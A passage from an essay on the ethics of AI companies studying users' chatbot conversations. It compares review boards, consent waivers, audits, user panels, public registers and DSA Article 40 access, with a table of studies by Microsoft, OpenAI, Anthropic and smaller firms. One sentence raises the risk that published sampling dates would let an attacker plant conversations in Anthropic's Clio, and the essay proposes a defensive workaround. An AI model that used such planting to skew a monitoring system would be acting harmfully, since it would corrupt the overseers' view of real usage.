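These are good protections, but readers can't tell which of them the reviewers required and which the researchers had already planned. Hicke and Tomlinson don't say who the reviewers were, whether any came from outside Microsoft, or whether they could have refused approval. Some other Microsoft Research papers name its institutional review board, which is registered with the US health department. The Copilot paper names a different process, which may not work the same way.

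An independent reviewer might have asked about the researchers' decision to link each person's conversations. They used an anonymous code to do this, because they could not study change in any other way. Six months of linked conversations could identify someone even if a single conversation about a divorce might not. Hicke, who was at Cornell University, did the work as a Microsoft intern. The paper mentions no review by Cornell, whose board had left the review of Facebook's experiment on emotions to Facebook.

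Published papers also come only from studies that went ahead, so the public can't tell from them how often Microsoft's reviewers reject a study. Microsoft could publish how many studies its reviewers have changed or turned down.

### Facebook's committee

Facebook described its own process in more detail in *Evolving the IRB* (2016), a law review article by Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who both worked there. Employees received training in privacy and security. A researcher first took a proposal to a senior manager who knew the field and decided whether it needed a fuller review, for example because the subject was sensitive. A standing committee of five employees, who could consult outside experts, carried out the fuller review.

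The reviewers considered four things: the benefits of the research to society, Facebook's users and the company; its possible harms; whether it matched what people expected; and how well it protected their information. The third criterion might have stopped the 2012 experiment, since few users expected Facebook to hide their friends' cheerful posts as a test. But the reviewers were five employees, who could only guess what users expected unless they asked them.

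Critics objected mainly that Facebook was reviewing its own research. An opinion piece in *Wired* that year argued that a board for this research should be independent of the company. The first step of the review was also weak, because a manager who wanted the results could exempt a proposal from further review.

Insiders have the advantage of knowing what the company stores, and they can act quickly. An outsider might not think to ask whether a contractor who reads a conversation can also see a summary of everything the chatbot remembers about the user. University boards also consist largely of the university's own employees, but the Common Rule requires them to have an outside member and doesn't let managers overrule their refusals. Facebook could have adopted both rules without giving up its insiders' knowledge.

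### What the papers report

Smaller companies also study conversations. Behnam and colleagues published ten people's conversations with an AI companion and had those people's explicit consent. The ethics committee of the company that held the data approved the study and the release. Behnam and colleagues state that this committee is not independent and that no institutional review board took part. Two of them are executives of Quis Lab, which produced the dataset. If Quis Lab also runs the companion app, as seems likely, the committee was judging its own bosses' project.

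Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, looked for signs that chatbots had persuaded people to buy things. He started from 317 conversations in a database belonging to Aiso, a company he founded, which helps brands appear in chatbots' answers. He describes the records as licensed, consent-based and stripped of identifying details, but adds that he did not recheck how each one was collected. He claims neither approval nor an exemption from an ethics board.

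The table compares these papers with those from the large developers.

| Study | Permission relied on | Reviewer named | Independence of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot users' habits | Microsoft Privacy Statement | Microsoft Research's Ethics, Privacy, and Compliance review | Internal; members not stated |
| OpenAI, deployment simulation | Users' setting for model improvement | Paper silent | Paper silent |
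| Anthropic, Clio | Privacy policy | Paper silent | Paper silent |
| Anthropic, disempowerment | Privacy policies and Clio's framework | Paper silent | Paper silent |
| Quis Lab, AI companion | Explicit consent of ten users | The data operator's ethics committee | Not independent, as the authors state |
| Aiso, purchase advice | Licensed records described as consent-based | None; no approval or exemption claimed | No reviewer |

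A study may have been reviewed even if the paper doesn't mention it. Williams and colleagues thank several people for feedback on the deployment simulation, and Tamkin and colleagues discuss the ethics of Clio at length, but neither team names anyone who could have stopped the work. The two small companies look worst in the table partly because their authors were candid. A journal or conference could stop rewarding researchers for leaving this out by requiring everyone who submits a paper on users' conversations to name the study's reviewer and say whether that reviewer could have rejected it. OpenAI can get outside approval, since an ethics board approved its trial with MIT.

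### Would Anthropic's study have qualified for a waiver?

The Common Rule's five conditions for waiving consent are a well-tested way to decide when researchers may go ahead without asking, even where the rule doesn't apply. Anthropic's disempowerment study is a good case to try them on. Models read the main sample of 1.5 million conversations. A person read 50 others drawn from users' feedback, deliberately including many that a model had rated severe. The researchers also looked at a handful of feedback conversations in which users seemed to have been harmed. A board would probably judge the conversations read by models separately from those read by people.

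It is debatable whether the risk was minimal. The paper describes only groups of conversations, but some of these concerned abuse or plans for suicide, so a leak could do serious harm. The published descriptions also contain short phrases in quotation marks. Sharma and colleagues call them illustrative rather than verbatim, but one includes what looks like an invented name from a particular user's conversations, which someone who knew that user might recognise. A board would also ask how long Anthropic kept the models' notes on each conversation and who could open them.

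The second condition is that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. They probably meet it for the main sample. Anthropic could have put a question on every user's screen, as it did when it changed its terms, but the count would have been wrong if the people affected had refused more often than others. This reason doesn't cover the 50 conversations that a person read. Those conversations were not meant to represent users in general, so the researchers could have asked people until 50 agreed.

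The third condition is that the study needed identifiable information. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they had no use for names. Clio counts accounts to discard groups that come from too few people, but a random code for each account would be enough. The study would therefore have trouble meeting the condition if the models worked on conversations that were still attached to accounts. The condition causes little difficulty if Anthropic removed the account details before the models read anything, but only Anthropic knows whether it did.

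A board could argue either way about whether the waiver meets the fourth condition, which is that it must not harm people's rights or welfare. The researchers describe no action against any user. But users' rights depend partly on where they live, and the researchers don't say how many lived in Europe, where the law gives health information special protection. They also don't say whether the sample included people who had opted out of training. A board might reasonably treat opting out like a refusal of broad consent, which no board may override.

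The last condition is to give people further information afterwards, whenever appropriate. Sharma and colleagues published their results but describe no message to users, so on the published evidence the study doesn't meet this condition. It would also have been the easiest condition to meet, since Anthropic could have told all its consumer users that it had studied a random sample from one week in December. It should not have written only to the people in distress, because that would have required tracing them.

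A board would probably have granted the waiver for the main sample once Anthropic had answered these questions and agreed to send the message. It would have had good reason to insist on consent for the conversations that a person read. Clicking a thumbs-up button is a weak substitute for it, especially when the researchers were looking for the most troubling conversations.

### Boards and principles

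In 2013, before Facebook published its experiment, the American law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards". A company that studied its customers would appoint a small committee of people with varied training, who would judge each project by principles fixed in advance. The company would keep control of the review, and a committee of its own employees could decide within days. But employees will seldom stop a project that their employer badly wants. Facebook later set up a committee much like the one Calo proposed, and it met the same objection.

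A stronger board would include outsiders with the power to reject a study. It would also be slower, and delaying safety research can hurt people. If a board took three weeks to approve a study that led to a better model, users in crisis would wait three more weeks for it.

University boards reduce such delays through expedited review. One experienced member can approve certain kinds of low-risk research alone, but only the full board can refuse it. A developer's board could also approve routine procedures once a year, such as replaying 200,000 conversations before each release, and reserve its meetings for studies in which people read sensitive conversations or change how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

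The *Menlo Report* (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, offers principles for such a board to apply. It concerns research on computer networks, where one study can affect thousands of people who never hear of it. It takes three principles from older medical ethics: respect for persons, doing good while avoiding harm, and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

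The *Menlo Report* asks researchers to consider everyone their work might affect, not only the people they study. This suits conversation logs, which mention many people who never used the chatbot, such as the patient of the fictional dialysis nurse Marta Kowal. The report also goes further than the Common Rule, which tells boards not to consider long-range effects. But it creates no new review body. Researchers apply the principles themselves, which takes little time, and nobody can make them do it. The principles would therefore be most useful to a board that already had the power to reject a study.

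### Auditors, users and public registers

An outside auditor could examine a company's studies once a year and compare what the researchers did with what they had told users and reviewers. This would not delay any study, but it would come too late for anyone already harmed by one. Developers have begun to give outsiders access, such as the Imperial College team that tested Clio and the organisations now evaluating OpenAI's models on its premises. But they test privacy protections or models, and don't judge whether a study should have taken place.

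The main problem with auditors is that the company usually chooses and pays them, so they have a reason not to offend it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for independent yearly audits, but these cover the duties in that law, not research ethics in general. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

A panel of users would give some power to the people whose conversations are studied. A developer could pick 20 users at random each year, pay them for their time, and let them question researchers and reject studies. If the panel met monthly, a study might wait up to a month for review. England's health service has a similar body, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which includes lay members and advises on research that uses patients' records without their consent.

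But a panel of 20 people can't represent hundreds of millions of users. If one user in 300 is in serious distress, a random panel of 20 has a 94% chance of including no one in distress. The company could reserve some seats for people who have recovered from a crisis. They would know better than most employees how it would have felt to learn that a researcher had studied their conversations.

Public registers need the fewest resources of these proposals. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans, so outsiders can check what the team later changed. The simulation's advantage over OpenAI's older test looked much more convincing (p = 0.006) before the team corrected its errors.

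A register of studies on users' conversations would also need to record how many conversations the researchers plan to use, with what permission, whether people will read them and who approved the plan. If it included studies that reviewers refused or companies never published, readers would see more than the approvals. Filling in an entry would take a few hours. Nobody could stop a study through the register, but journalists, regulators and users could object before it began.

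The best objection is that publishing the date of Anthropic's next sample in a register would make it easier for an attacker to plant conversations in Clio. Developers could address this by registering the plan in advance and adding the dates after drawing the sample.

### Researchers approved by a regulator

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a public authority decides on access instead. Researchers can apply for a very large platform's data to study risks to society in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator in the country where the company is established approves the application, the company must give the researchers access. It has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

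The process can take months. That is too slow for testing a model just before its release, but fast enough for checking OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. No outsider has been able to check those estimates.

The article covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large. These now include ChatGPT, but the Commission did not designate Claude in August. ChatGPT's regulator would presumably be the Irish one.

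Article 40 does not require anyone to review OpenAI's own research. A university team, which has less access to users' conversations, would have to justify its plan to a regulator, while OpenAI's employees could study the same conversations without outside approval.

The most serious objection is that each approved project could let more strangers see conversations that users never agreed to share with them. This matters more for chatbots than for social networks, where much of what researchers study is already public. The regulator could limit the exposure by making researchers work inside OpenAI's systems and letting them take away only totals.
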